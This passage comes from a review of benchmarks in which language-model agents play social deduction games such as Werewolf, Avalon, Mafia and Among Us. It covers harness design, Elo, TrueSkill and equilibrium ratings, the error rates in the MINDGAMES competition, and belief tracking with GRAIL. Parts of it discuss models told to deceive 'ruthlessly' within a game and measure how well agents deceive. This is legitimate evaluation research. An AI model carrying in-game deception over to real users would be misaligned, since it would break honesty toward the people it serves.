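Other harnesses make agents bid for the chance to speak, so they have to judge when to speak as well as what to say. *Even More Deception* (2026) follows the earlier Werewolf Arena set-up, in which everyone bids before each of eight speaking turns. High bids carry no penalty, so an agent could always bid the maximum. In *WOLF* (2025), bids run from 0 to 10, and players who often bid too high lose influence later. Ties slightly favour players whom the last speaker mentioned, so an accused player is more likely to get to reply.

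The harness also determines whether the werewolves or mafia can plan together. Mafia members in the MINDGAMES arena share a private channel. In *Even More Deception*, one werewolf chooses the victim alone because the werewolves might otherwise fail to agree, but this removes a test of cooperation.

Researchers also choose how long messages can be. Light and colleagues limit the number of sentences an agent may say, to stay within the discussion limit in the game's rules. Players in Song's televised games averaged about 390 tokens (words or pieces of words) per speech. In the persuasion trials, models lost much of their advantage when researchers limited them to human speed and length. A tight limit in Werewolf may have a similar effect, because an agent with only two sentences cannot answer every accusation.

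Memory matters because a lie on the third day may contradict something from the first. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give agents the full history, but if it is too long for the model, the harness drops the earliest 25% and tries again. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), one of the first studies of language models playing Werewolf, agents saw the last 15 messages, a selection of important earlier ones and their own written reflections. Five players saying two sentences per round can produce 5,000 words in a game of Avalon, so Light and colleagues had agents rewrite a running summary after every mission. In their basic version, the update included the mission's result but not how each player had voted, to keep the comparison with simple bots fair. Those agents therefore had little chance to use the voting record that makes Avalon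 distinctive.

*WOLF* goes further and keeps suspicion scores. After each public statement, the other players judge how deceptive it was, and the harness blends the new judgement with the old score. If the new judgement counts for 30%, a player with a suspicion score of 0.8 who makes a statement rated 0.2 gets a new score of 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62, so the player remains under suspicion after one convincing answer. An agent with these scores does not have to remember who seemed dishonest earlier, so its success is weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

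Agents also make illegal moves, such as voting for a dead player, or give unreadable replies, and the consequences differ between test environments. In Game Arena, an agent whose replies remain unreadable after several attempts loses its turn. In Secret Mafia, two invalid votes in a row remove the player from the game, but the simulator silently corrects invalid moves by the doctor and detective. *AvalonBench* uses a separate language model to turn an agent's reply into a valid move, which worked every time in pilot tests. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) had to drop Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B because they could not cope with the game's complexity.

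Finally, the instructions affect what agents will do. Game Arena tells them to put their team's victory ahead of their own survival, and without this a Seer might never risk speaking up. *The Secret Agenda* prompts the model to play "ruthlessly to win". Lies under such a prompt are evidence that a model can and will deceive when a game calls for it, but not that it would do so without such an instruction.

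### From early contests to language models

Programs played Werewolf before large language models existed. In the 2010s, researchers in Japan started the AIWolf contests, in which programs mostly communicated in a restricted artificial language. The contests later added a natural-language division. Xu and colleagues note that earlier systems for such games generally either restricted the language or needed a lot of human-labelled data.

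Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, was the best-known system of the second kind. It combined a language model with a separate system for strategic planning, and it reached a human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Diplomacy players often break promises, but they have no secret teams. Song and colleagues contrast Diplomacy, where players form long-term alliances, with Werewolf, where they have little time to speak and depend more on how they phrase things.

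Studies with general-purpose language models followed in 2023. O'Gara published *Hoodwinked* in August, and in September Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 control all seven players in Werewolf without extra training. In October, *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) used a language model to work out the hidden roles and reinforcement learning to improve the agent's decisions.

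*AvalonBench* appeared the same month and compared GPT-3.5 with simple bots that ignored discussion and votes and considered only how many "fail" choices each mission received. On the good side, against evil bots, GPT-3.5 won 22.2% of its games, while a bot in the same position won 38.2%. On the evil side, GPT-3.5 won 66.7% and the bot won 61.8%. These early experiments were also small. Xu and colleagues ran 50 games per condition, which leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on a win rate near 50%. By comparison, the Werewolf results in *Game Arena* come from more than 31,000 games.

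## What wins and rankings measure

A win rate is easy to interpret when every agent faces the same opponents. On a public leaderboard, agents usually meet different opponents, play different roles and have different teammates, so an agent that wins 60% of its games may be better than one that wins 70%. Organisers therefore convert results into ratings, which are estimates of skill computed from wins and losses against other players.

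### Elo and TrueSkill

Elo, a system from chess, predicts a result from the difference between two ratings. If a player's rating is *d* points above its opponent's, its expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. If the gap is 430 points, the higher-rated player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−430/400)), or about 92%. The AREG tournament uses an update multiplier of 24, so that player would gain about 2 points for a win and lose about 22 for a loss. The expected score depends only on the difference between ratings, so a rating of 1,500 cannot be interpreted without knowing the other ratings in the pool.

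Elo works only for games between two sides, while TrueSkill, which Microsoft Research developed for Xbox Live, also handles teams and free-for-alls. TextArena's *How We Calculate TrueSkill* describes the version used in the MINDGAMES arena, which runs on TextArena. Each player has a mean, μ, which estimates the player's skill, and an uncertainty, σ, which shrinks as the player completes more games. Newcomers to the arena start with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.3. Under the standard settings and with no draws, when one newcomer beats another, the winner's μ rises to 29.2, the loser's drops to 20.8, and σ falls to 7.2 for both.

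The uncertainty matters when two ratings are close. The top two small-model agents in the final stage of Secret Mafia had ratings of 27.2 and 23.8, each with a σ of 2.8. If the two estimates are independent, the chance that the higher-rated agent was actually stronger is only about 80%.

In a team game, a rating system also has to divide the credit. Suppose a village wins because one agent identifies the mafia and persuades two others, while a fourth votes for an innocent player. Standard TrueSkill adds up the skills of each team's members, compares the totals, and raises the ratings of everyone on the winning team, including the fourth player. Ratings with a larger σ change more, but what each player did in the game doesn't affect the size of the change.

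A good player's contribution shows only over many games with different teammates. If an agent raises its team's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, it takes almost 400 games for the margin of error on its win rate to shrink to five percentage points, the size of the improvement.

### When the pool decides the ranking

A rating system that gives each agent a single number can't represent a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Suppose the favoured agent in each pair wins 70% of their games. If every pair plays equally often, each agent wins half of its games and all three have the same Elo rating.

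Now someone enters an exact copy of B. A usually beats two of its opponents and loses to the third, while C has the reverse. A's Elo rating settles about 35 points above those of B and its copy, and about 70 above C's. These ratings imply that A will beat C 60% of the time, but C still wins 70% of their games. A now tops the leaderboard even though nobody's play has changed. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (2024) proves more generally that when players' results don't fit on one scale, their long-run ratings depend on how often each pair meets.

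In the first stage of the MINDGAMES competition, some agents inflated their ratings by repeatedly beating weak baselines. The organisers had added baseline agents of varying strength to keep games going when few participants were online. Under Elo, an agent that leads a baseline by 430 points has an expected score of about 0.922. If it wins 99% of the time, it gains an average of 24 × (0.99 − 0.922), or about 1.6 points, per game until its rating catches up, even if it gets no better against strong opponents.

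### Equilibrium ratings

Researchers devised equilibrium ratings partly to stop duplicate entries from changing the ranking. Imagine two people who each choose an agent from the pool to play for them. Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that agent *a* beats *b* minus the probability that it loses. An equilibrium is a way of choosing agents, usually at random with fixed probabilities, that neither person can improve on alone. If both use the mixture *x*, then

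rating(*a*) = *u*(*a*, *x*) − *u*(*x*, *x*)

The rating of agent *a* is what a player would gain by always choosing *a* instead of following the equilibrium. No player can gain by leaving an equilibrium, so the highest possible rating is zero, and a negative rating is the amount the player would lose by choosing that agent.

With A, B and C from the example above, the equilibrium is to choose each a third of the time, and all three have a rating of zero. A fourth agent that wins 40% of its games against each of them has a rating of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If someone enters a copy of B, B and the copy share B's third and every rating stays the same. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) calls this property clone invariance. It traces the two-player method, known as Nash averaging, to a 2018 paper, and notes that some later extensions to more players do not guarantee clone invariance.

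*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes equilibrium ratings that are guaranteed not to change when redundant data is added, for any number of players. In a comparison of language models, adding 250 adversarial prompts sharply lowered one model's Elo ranking, while redundant prompts left the equilibrium ratings unchanged. The method can also split a rating into contributions from the other players' choices, weighted by how often each choice occurs in the equilibrium. In Werewolf, this could show which opponents or teammates a model's rating depends on.

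Beating opponents that are too weak to appear in the equilibrium does not raise an agent's equilibrium rating. This makes sense for finding the agent that would do best against the strongest opponents, but less sense if the agent will mostly deal with ordinary counterparts.

### Werewolf in Game Arena

*Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (Kaggle, 2026) describes Kaggle's Werewolf benchmark as a test of communication, teamwork and deduction from incomplete information. The leaderboard Kelly published on 2 February 2026 ranks models by "equilibrium rating", but Kelly does not explain how Kaggle calculates it. The name and Google DeepMind's involvement suggest that Kaggle uses the method above, perhaps with changes.

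Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in the evaluation, dated 22 January 2026. Kelly doesn't say how many games the ranking is based on, and they may not be the same games used in the separate paper on Game Arena. Google owns both Kaggle and the two leading models, though Kelly calls the platform independent, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the result. The leaderboard also lists each model's average cost per game, which helps to show whether a model is winning by using much more computing power.

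### The Foaster.ai tournament

The French startup Foaster.ai ran a smaller Werewolf tournament in 2025. According to *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, seven models took part and each pair played ten games. That makes 210 games in total and 60 per model.

Each game has two werewolves and four villagers. One villager is a Seer, and another is a Witch, who can save one victim and kill one player during the game. Before the first night, the players elect a mayor who breaks tied votes. Foaster.ai added the election because players otherwise have almost nothing to discuss on the first day.

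The Decoder reported that GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games and had an Elo rating of 1,492. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 63.3% and 1,261, and GPT-OSS-120B came last with 15% and 980. GPT-5 lost only two of its 60 games. Since the roles were balanced, it must have won at least 28 of about 30 games as the village, which would usually lose if everyone voted at random.

The ratings understate GPT-5's lead. The Elo formula gives it an expected win rate of about 87% against its six opponents, well below its actual rate. For GPT-OSS-120B, the expected rate is 21% and the actual rate is 15%. This is probably because Elo ratings start close together and change only a little after each game, so 60 games were too few for the highest and lowest ratings to settle.

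The order of the models in the middle of the ranking means little. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5-mini had ratings of 1,188, 1,176 and 1,173. The 15-point gap between the first and third corresponds to a 52% chance of winning for the higher-rated model, but a win rate near 50% measured over 60 games has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

Foaster.ai also gives each model separate ratings as a werewolf and as a villager, which is important when roles differ in difficulty. The small tournament in *Carrot Parsnip* shows how much an overall score can hide. Five models played 250 games of a social deduction game with two sides, and Grok 4.1 Fast did best with 71 wins in 100 appearances. In one role it won 78% of its games, while the next best model won 32%. In the other role, Llama 4 Maverick beat it by 76% to 64%. (The table and text seem to disagree about which role was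 which.)

### One model per team or a mixed table

In the games that Foaster.ai describes, one model plays both werewolves and another plays the whole village. This largely solves the problem of shared credit, because every member of a team is the same model. It also makes even a small number of games informative, since a model that plays all four villagers influences the result much more than one that plays a single villager.

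The disadvantage is that two copies of a model may settle on the same plan without having to persuade each other, so the result is weak evidence of how well that model would work with strangers. Copies also share weaknesses. If one villager falls for a certain kind of lie, the other three may fall for it too, leaving no one to correct the mistake.

Teammates who think alike can give themselves away. In one of the games that Foaster.ai describes, two Grok 4 werewolves defended each other so consistently that a village of Qwen3 models noticed the pattern and voted one out, and the Witch then killed the other. In another game, a Grok 4 werewolf exposed by the real Seer claimed to be the Seer. His partner backed him up, and the remaining villager, played by GPT-OSS-120B, believed them. Two games can't establish a cycle, but they suggest that the same style may work against one village and fail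 against another.

At a mixed table, each seat can have a different agent. An agent then has to persuade teammates that reason differently, which is closer to how people play and to how agents from different companies would interact. However, it takes many more games to separate an agent's skill from its teammates' skill. Newer benchmarks add more complicated games, such as Blood on the Clocktower in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026), but this trade-off remains.

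A compromise is to change only one player and keep the others fixed. If replacing a single villager raises the village's win rate from 40% to 50%, the improvement is due to either the replacement or luck. The result applies only to that set of teammates and opponents.

### The MINDGAMES arena and its errors

The MINDGAMES competition used mixed tables. Across two stages, 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games. Participants could revise their agents during the first stage, which ran from July to October 2025. For the final stage, in October and November, the organisers froze the submissions and reset the ratings. One division accepted only open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the other accepted any model. The entries ranged from specially trained small models to elaborate scaffolding around GPT-5.

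The arena had three games besides Secret Mafia. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide 20 units among three battlefields, and whoever sends more units to a battlefield wins it. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, three players talk and then privately choose whether to cooperate with or betray each opponent. In Codenames, one member of each team gives a one-word clue so that a teammate can pick out the right words on a board.

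After the competition, the organisers and participants examined what the rankings had measured. *MINDGAMES* reports how often games contained an invalid action, and how the simulator dealt with it:

| Game | Final-stage games | Games with an error, first stage | Games with an error, final stage | What an invalid action does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1,012 | 0% | 0% | Becomes "cooperate" |
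| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 16.5% | 8.5% | Two in a row lose the game |
| Codenames | 879 | 85.4% | 38.6% | An illegal clue loses the game at once |
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 77.9% | 50.3% | Two invalid votes in a row remove the player; the simulator corrects the doctor and detective |

The zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma is misleading because the simulator treats an agent's nonsense response as cooperation and doesn't record an error. An opponent can profit from this failure by defecting in the same round, which earns 5 points instead of the 3 for mutual cooperation.

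### How another agent's mistake becomes a win

Colonel Blotto shows most clearly how forfeits can inflate win rates, because it has only two players. In the final stage of the small-model division, an agent from the team Odyssean forfeited 77 of its 79 games. Corleone, another team's agent, won 73 of its 183 games (39.9%), but 71 of those wins came from opponents forfeiting. It won only two of the other 112 games.

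In this case, TrueSkill was a better measure of skill than the win rate. Corleone's rating was 17.4, far below the 29.8 of the agent above it, because beating an opponent with a very low rating raises a player's rating only slightly. Ratings therefore correct for weak opponents, provided the system can attribute the result to the player who caused it.

In Secret Mafia, players can win because another player makes a formatting error. Suppose the mafia kill a villager on the first night, leaving two mafia members and three villagers. During the day, one villager twice fails to write a vote that the simulator can read, so the simulator removes that villager. The mafia now equal the villagers in number, so both mafia members win at once, even if neither has said anything persuasive. If the removed player had been in the mafia, the village would have had only one opponent left to find. Errors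 like this probably explain why games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12.

These are the five highest-rated agents in the small-model division:

| Team | TrueSkill | Win rate | Games | Games with its own error | Games with another player's error | Games another player forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 27.2 | 73.1% | 130 | 4 | 129 | 61 |
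| Tungsten | 23.8 | 64.4% | 132 | 10 | 131 | 63 |
| Odyssean | 18.4 | 46.2% | 106 | 0 | 105 | 46 |
| Phoebus | 12.5 | 48.4% | 122 | 11 | 121 | 58 |
| Order of the Phoenix | 6.1 | 13.6% | 132 | 111 | 92 | 53 |

The top four agents in the Secret Mafia ranking rarely made errors, but another player made one in almost every game they played. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the ranking mostly reflects how well agents survived other players' failures and should not count as a direct measure of skill at social deduction.

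Much of the error came from one agent, Order of the Phoenix, which made errors in 111 of its 132 games. The division's seven rated agents together played only enough games to fill about 130 to 150 tables, so Order of the Phoenix must have sat at nearly all of them. Half of all final-stage Secret Mafia games had no errors, but the top agents in this division had only one error-free game each.

The evidence that errors decided the order at the top is weaker. Odyssean made no errors and still lost more than half of its games. Phoebus won 59 games, and 58 of its games included a forfeit by another player. If every forfeit had given Phoebus a win, it would have won only one of its other 64 games, which is unlikely. Some of the players who dropped out were probably its own teammates, so their errors would have hurt it. Reliability clearly separated Order of the Phoenix from the others, but it does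 not explain why RLGaming did so much better than Odyssean. Comparing each agent's win rate in games with and without forfeits would help settle this, and the organisers have released the data needed.

*MINDGAMES* proposes a warning rule for future competitions. If more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical broken-off game ends before half its expected length, readers should treat the ranking as a measure of robustness to other agents' failures.

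### The same games under other measures

The ranking also depends on the measure used. If the small-model division used win rates instead of TrueSkill, Phoebus would overtake Odyssean, and Order of the Phoenix would fall from fifth to last. In the unrestricted division, an agent from the team Awu won 77.4% of its games but came eighth with a rating of −0.1, while the third-placed agent won 66.0% and had a rating of 4.7. Both ratings have a σ of 2.8 and each agent played only about 50 games, so neither measure is enough to tell with confidence which was better.

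The winner of the unrestricted division won more of its games than the winner of the small-model division (82.7% versus 73.1%) but had a lower rating (13.9 versus 27.2). *MINDGAMES* reports that unrestricted agents also generally collected more total reward but had lower TrueSkill ratings. It attributes this partly to the small-model agents' wins over failing opponents, and it advises against comparing ratings across the two divisions.

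Unequal team sizes may be another cause. Standard TrueSkill adds up the skills of a team's players, so it gives four newcomers about a 99% chance of beating two. In Secret Mafia the two mafia members often win, and each win is scored as a huge upset, so four villagers lose many points and only two mafia members gain them. When the village wins, ratings hardly move. The average rating therefore falls until it is near zero, where four players are no longer rated as stronger than two. This would explain why an agent based on GPT-OSS-120B won 50.6% of its 538 games and still had a rating of −3.7. TextArena uses a modified version of TrueSkill, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, the starting value of 25 does not represent average skill in this game.

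Agents with similar ratings can also play very differently. *MINDGAMES* converted each agent's messages into lists of numbers that represent their content and style, and compared the averages. In Secret Mafia, Tungsten's messages were quite different from those of RLGaming, Odyssean and Phoebus. A ranking does not show these differences in style, or which styles relied on anticipating the other players.

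### A frozen pool of opponents

The organisers created the MindGames Reference Set, a fixed group of agents from the small-model division, to make later results comparable. For Secret Mafia, it contains the top four agents in the table above. A new agent plays 96 games against them. Each game needs six players, so one of the four appears twice. The schedule rotates which agent is duplicated and which seat the new agent takes. Fixed random seeds make everything in the games repeatable except the agents' replies.

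This design addresses three faults of the live competition. Every newcomer faces the same opponents, so its score does not depend on who else has entered. Only the newcomer's rating changes, which removes the incentive to collect wins against weak baselines. The four reference agents are also fairly reliable, having forfeited between 0% and 9% of their final-stage games, compared with 33% for Order of the Phoenix. If those rates hold and forfeits are independent, at least one reference agent will still forfeit in nearly a fifth of games. By comparison, another player forfeited in almost half of the top agents' final-stage games.

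The reference agents' frozen ratings still come from the games that the audit found unreliable, and any errors in them carry over to a newcomer's TrueSkill rating. The newcomer's win rate against the pool is easier to interpret, but its margin of error is about 10 percentage points overall and about 17 for the roughly 32 games played as mafia. *MINDGAMES* warns that five different agents are far fewer than the 15 or more needed for stable live ratings, and recommends reporting errors before any rating.

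The pool will also become less useful over time. All four opponents use small models from 2025, so strong agents may eventually beat them nearly every time. Developers can practise against them as often as they like, so an agent may learn these opponents' habits without getting better at understanding unfamiliar ones.

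## How well agents infer hidden roles

A village's win is weak evidence of how well any one villager inferred the roles. However, the harness records every player's role, so researchers can compare an agent's beliefs with the actual roles. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) gives this as a reason to study deception in Avalon, since researchers can measure exactly how often agents detect evil players.

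### Measuring beliefs apart from wins

A belief probe is a private question that researchers ask an agent during play, such as how likely it thinks each other player is to be evil. They ask at fixed points, for example before and after a discussion, to see how the discussion changed the answer. They can also use recorded games. *InMind* (2025) has models infer roles round by round in 25 six-player Avalon games between experienced human players.

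When an agent answers with a probability, the score should reward it for reporting its real uncertainty. The Brier score does this with a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for an evil player and 0 for a good one. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that Ben is evil. Its expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 if it says 80%, and 0.2 if it exaggerates and says 100%. Scores that reward agents for reporting their true beliefs are called proper scoring rules, and *Observer, Not Player* (2025) uses them to judge how well models understand a game they are watching.

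Votes are a second measure, which researchers can collect without asking the agent anything extra, but they reflect tactics as well as beliefs. A villager may vote for its second-strongest suspect because nobody else will vote for the strongest, and a werewolf often votes for someone it knows to be innocent.

To tell bad reasoning from bad luck, one has to compare an agent's belief about a player's role with the probability that the evidence supports. The true role isn't always the right standard, because an agent that thinks an innocent player is probably evil may have reasoned correctly from misleading evidence.

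### A Bayesian update over roles

In the earlier five-player Avalon example, a good player (Eve) stayed behind with two others (Carol and Dave) while a team of two (Alice and Bob) failed its mission. Eve could rule out Carol and Dave as the evil pair, so the probability of being evil was 60% each for Alice and Bob and 40% each for Carol and Dave. A fuller calculation also accounts for how evil players behave.

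Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting probability of each possible evil pair, here 1/6, by the chance that this pair would have produced the result, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Eve therefore needs to know how often evil players fail a mission. *AVCORP* (2026), which tests agents in a five-player version of the game, notes that they may let one succeed to keep their cover. Suppose that each evil player on a mission chooses "fail" 70% of the time, independently of the other. The chance of a failed mission is then

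- 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if Alice and Bob are both evil
- 0.7 for each of the four pairs that include exactly one of them
- 0 if Carol and Dave are the evil pair

These add up to 0.91 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.71. Alice belongs to the first pair and to two of the other four, so

P(Alice is evil | the mission failed) = (0.91 + 2 × 0.7) / 3.71 = 62%

The same goes for Bob, while Carol and Dave fall to 38%. The extra work has made little difference so far.

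It makes more difference when a mission succeeds. Suppose Alice, Carol and Eve go on the second mission and it succeeds. This rules out no more pairs, because evil players can choose "pass". But Eve should multiply each pair's weight by 0.3 for every member who was on the mission. The pair of Bob and Dave, who both stayed behind, keeps its weight of 0.7, while the pair of Alice and Carol drops from 0.7 to 0.063.

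| Player | At the start | After the failure | After the success | After both, if evil players fail only 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 50% | 62% | 38% | 58% |
| Bob | 50% | 62% | 81% | 71% |
| Carol | 50% | 38% | 19% | 29% |
| Dave | 50% | 38% | 63% | 42% |

Dave has become the second suspect without going on any missions. The last column repeats the calculation for more cautious evil players, and there the second suspect is Alice. Eve's conclusion therefore depends on how she expects evil players to behave, which depends on what they want and how much suspicion they think they can risk. Someone has to supply the 70% before a program can do the arithmetic.

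### Giving belief tracking to a probabilistic model

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) begins with an easier puzzle. Two of five players are evil, and two missions fail, one with Alice and Bob and the other with Carol and Dave. Each mission must have had one evil player, so Eve is certainly good. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 did not reach this conclusion. A model's sample answer in the paper gives all five players a 50% chance of being evil, which is correct for everyone except Eve.

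Their agent, GRAIL, uses a separate probabilistic model for this kind of reasoning. It plays only on the good side, in a six-player version of Avalon with two evil players and no special roles such as Merlin. A small neural network estimates how likely each player is to be evil, based on who went on each mission, who approved the team and whether the mission succeeded. Rahimirad and colleagues trained it on the records of more than 100,000 earlier games, without the conversations, and later found that 2,500 to 5,000 games would have been enough. A factor graph, a network of unknown quantities and the constraints that link them, then combines the estimates with the rule that exactly two players are evil.

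In GRAIL, the language model reads the conversation and judges only whether suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same. GRAIL converts this answer into a starting probability that the player is evil of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5, where β is close to zero early in the game and grows later. With β = 0.1, "higher" multiplies the odds that a player is evil by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which would raise a 40% probability to about 50%. This could change GRAIL's vote, because it approves a team only if it rates every member as more likely to be good than evil. GRAIL uses a fixed rule for these decisions and the language model to write its messages.

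GRAIL also takes a shortcut by comparing the most likely evil pair that includes Dave with the most likely one that does not, instead of adding up every evil pair that includes him. In the example above, this would put Dave at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.273) = 72%, while the full calculation gives 63%. The shortcut is good at finding the most likely pair, but its numbers are not quite probabilities.

### Results against larger models

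Rahimirad and colleagues tested each agent by having four copies of it play the good side against four kinds of evil team, with 20 games against each kind. GRAIL, which used GPT-4.1 to handle the conversation, won 60 of its 80 games. The full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 won 57, and OpenAI's o4-mini won 30. ReCon, a prompting method also using GPT-4.1, won 34.

The three-game difference between GRAIL and DeepSeek-R1 is too small to show that GRAIL is better. But GRAIL got a similar result while generating about 4,000 tokens per game, compared with about 45,000 for the reasoning agents. DeepSeek-R1's score means that a language model can play the good side well without a separate probabilistic model, if it is large enough and has time to reason.

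Smaller models need more help from the graph. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Rahimirad and colleagues' agent won 75% of games when it relied on the graph alone and ignored the model's reading of the conversation. When they removed the graph and kept only the language model's judgements, results got much worse as the model got smaller. This comparison is a little unfair to the language model, which could still answer only "higher", "lower" or "same" and so couldn't express that Bob was slightly suspicious and Dave almost certainly evil.

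Larger models also judged the other players more accurately. Rahimirad and colleagues treated "higher" as a prediction that a player was evil and scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of accused players who were evil with the share of evil players who were accused. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.47, the 70-billion one 0.60 and the 405-billion one 0.73. Saying "higher" about all five other players would score 0.57, so only the largest model was clearly using the conversation well. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.25, which gives the model's opinion more weight, lowered the accuracy of GRAIL's beliefs from 0.89 to 0.76 with the smallest model. With the largest model the accuracy stayed between 0.88 and 0.90, so in games between models even good judgements about the conversation added little to what the missions and votes already showed.

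Much of the difficulty for small models therefore seems to be keeping track of which combinations of roles are still possible. But GRAIL's performance does not show that the rest of the task is easy for them, or that GRAIL understands the other players. Rahimirad and colleagues describe its reasoning as first-order theory of mind, meaning beliefs about others but not about what others believe. Its neural network has learned how evil players tended to act in past games but does not represent what they want, so it is closer to the statistical record that Ho and colleagues contrast with a causal model of other minds.

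### Results against people

Rahimirad and colleagues also ran 15 sessions with three people each. Two played the evil side, and the third joined three agents on the good side without knowing they were agents. Each group played one game with GRAIL and one with o4-mini, in random order. The good side won 10 of the 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of the 15 with o4-mini.

Rahimirad and colleagues call GRAIL the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study. The difference between GRAIL and o4-mini falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), and the human opponents were novices. The votes on proposed teams are better evidence, because GRAIL was significantly better than both o4-mini and the human players at approving good teams and rejecting ones with an evil member. Participants also rated GRAIL's comments as more helpful than those of o4-mini or the human players.

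The win rate partly reflects the number of copies on the team. In a separate set of games between agents, Rahimirad and colleagues replaced ReCon agents on the good side one at a time:

| Good side | Games won out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 4 ReCon | 8 |
| 1 GRAIL, 3 ReCon | 9 |
| 2 GRAIL, 2 ReCon | 17 |
| 3 GRAIL, 1 ReCon | 26 |
| 4 GRAIL | 27 |

A single GRAIL agent made almost no difference, while three did nearly as well as four. A team needs four of the six votes to go on a mission, and three agents that follow the same rule supply three of those four without persuading anyone. The games against people also had three GRAIL agents. Rahimirad and colleagues admit that GRAIL often fails to explain its reasoning persuasively, so a single agent might well identify the evil players and still lose.

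People were also harder to read than models. GRAIL's beliefs still moved in the right direction during a game, but it rarely became very confident. The language model's reading of the conversation also mattered more than it had against other agents. Results from games between models may therefore overstate how well an agent would detect people's lies.

### Detection and ratings in Among Us

Researchers can read GRAIL's beliefs directly from the program as numbers, but they have to ask an ordinary language model agent what it believes. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) asked agents for their beliefs at fixed points during the meetings in Among Us. The benchmark, AmongUs-X, covers 21 model families and more than 8,700 games, each with five to seven players and one or two impostors. Mirakhor uses the agents' stated beliefs and the simulator's record of events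 to compute eight measures of how well agents detect impostors, deceive others, influence the group and keep their claims consistent with what happened.

Crewmates' win-based ratings correlated at 0.81 with how well they detected impostors. Impostors' ratings correlated at only 0.22 with how well they deceived the others, and at 0.47 with how well they survived. Mirakhor concludes that win-based ratings track detection but miss deception entirely. "Entirely" is too strong, because the comparison covers only about 20 models. By a standard approximation, the 95% range is about −0.25 to 0.60 for the deception correlation and 0.57 to 0.92 for the detection correlation, so the link between ratings and detection is well established.

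A crewmate's rating is therefore a fair guide to its detection skill, at least in this game. But detection may not have caused the wins, since crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, and a more capable model may be better at both.

Models that were good at detecting impostors tended to do badly as impostors when they played against copies of themselves (a correlation of −0.62). This may be because copies of a good detector are harder to fool, which is a simpler explanation than a conflict between the two skills.

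The harness contributes to the detection scores too. If an agent sees a kill, the simulator labels the event as confirmed eyewitness testimony, so the agent can identify the killer without inferring anything about anyone's mind. The harness also divides each debate into stages. When Mirakhor removed this structure, crewmates' accuracy at ejecting impostors fell by 21.6 percentage points.

Mirakhor reports that the agents' stated beliefs were well calibrated. For example, of the players given a 70% chance of being an impostor, about 70% were impostors. The benchmark measures calibration using both the probabilities that agents state and those the model assigns to possible answers, so the result depends less on how agents express confidence. However, the published curves pool the models together, so one model's overconfidence could cancel out another's underconfidence. Agents can also be well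 calibrated without being able to tell impostors from crewmates. A crewmate facing one impostor among four other players could give each a 25% chance in every game and be perfectly calibrated.

Larger open models were better at detection, and GRAIL's results showed the same pattern for judgements based on conversation. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that neither larger models nor standard reasoning enhancements reliably improve social strategic behaviour. Inferring roles may be an exception, perhaps because it is more like an ordinary reasoning puzzle than choosing what to say is.

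### Influence in a word game

Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* studied nine models in a word-impostor game like Undercover, with four players and one impostor. Across 90,720 games, impostors won between 27.8% and 69.0% of the time. If each vote removed one player at random, the impostor would survive 75% of the time, so the descriptions and votes carried information about who the impostor was.

Models that were better at recognising the impostor tended to get better results, but the correlation (about 0.61) was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The large number of games makes each model's score precise, but it adds little certainty about the correlation, which compares only nine models.

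An agent's position in the voting network was a much better guide to its influence. Fu builds the network from who votes for whom, and more central agents were more effective at forming coalitions (a correlation of about 0.87). Some of that correlation may arise because the network and the measure of influence both rely on votes. The correlation also doesn't show how an agent became central. Others may have found its argument convincing, or it may just have voted the way most of them already planned to.

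Agents that were aware of their team coordinated worse than agents that were not, so more information did not always help. Fu randomised the speaking order and found that speaking in the middle or at the end lowered an impostor's chance of winning by only about 1.1 percentage points.

### Comparing models with skilled players

None of these measures tests whether an agent acted as a good player would have. Song and colleagues made that comparison using WereBench, their dataset of recordings of televised Werewolf games. They picked decisive moments involving the most valuable player on the winning side and gave each model only the information public at the time.

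For speech, the model chooses among nine options, one of which describes what the player really did. The questions cover five skills, including inferring roles, reasoning about lies and weighing alternative actions. For decisions, the model names the player it would vote against, which Song and colleagues compare with the real player's vote. It also lists the likely members of the other side, which they compare with the true roles. These are the results for five of the fifteen models, all from 2025:

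| Model | Speech | Same vote as the player | Identifying opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 73% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 64% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 62% | 62% |
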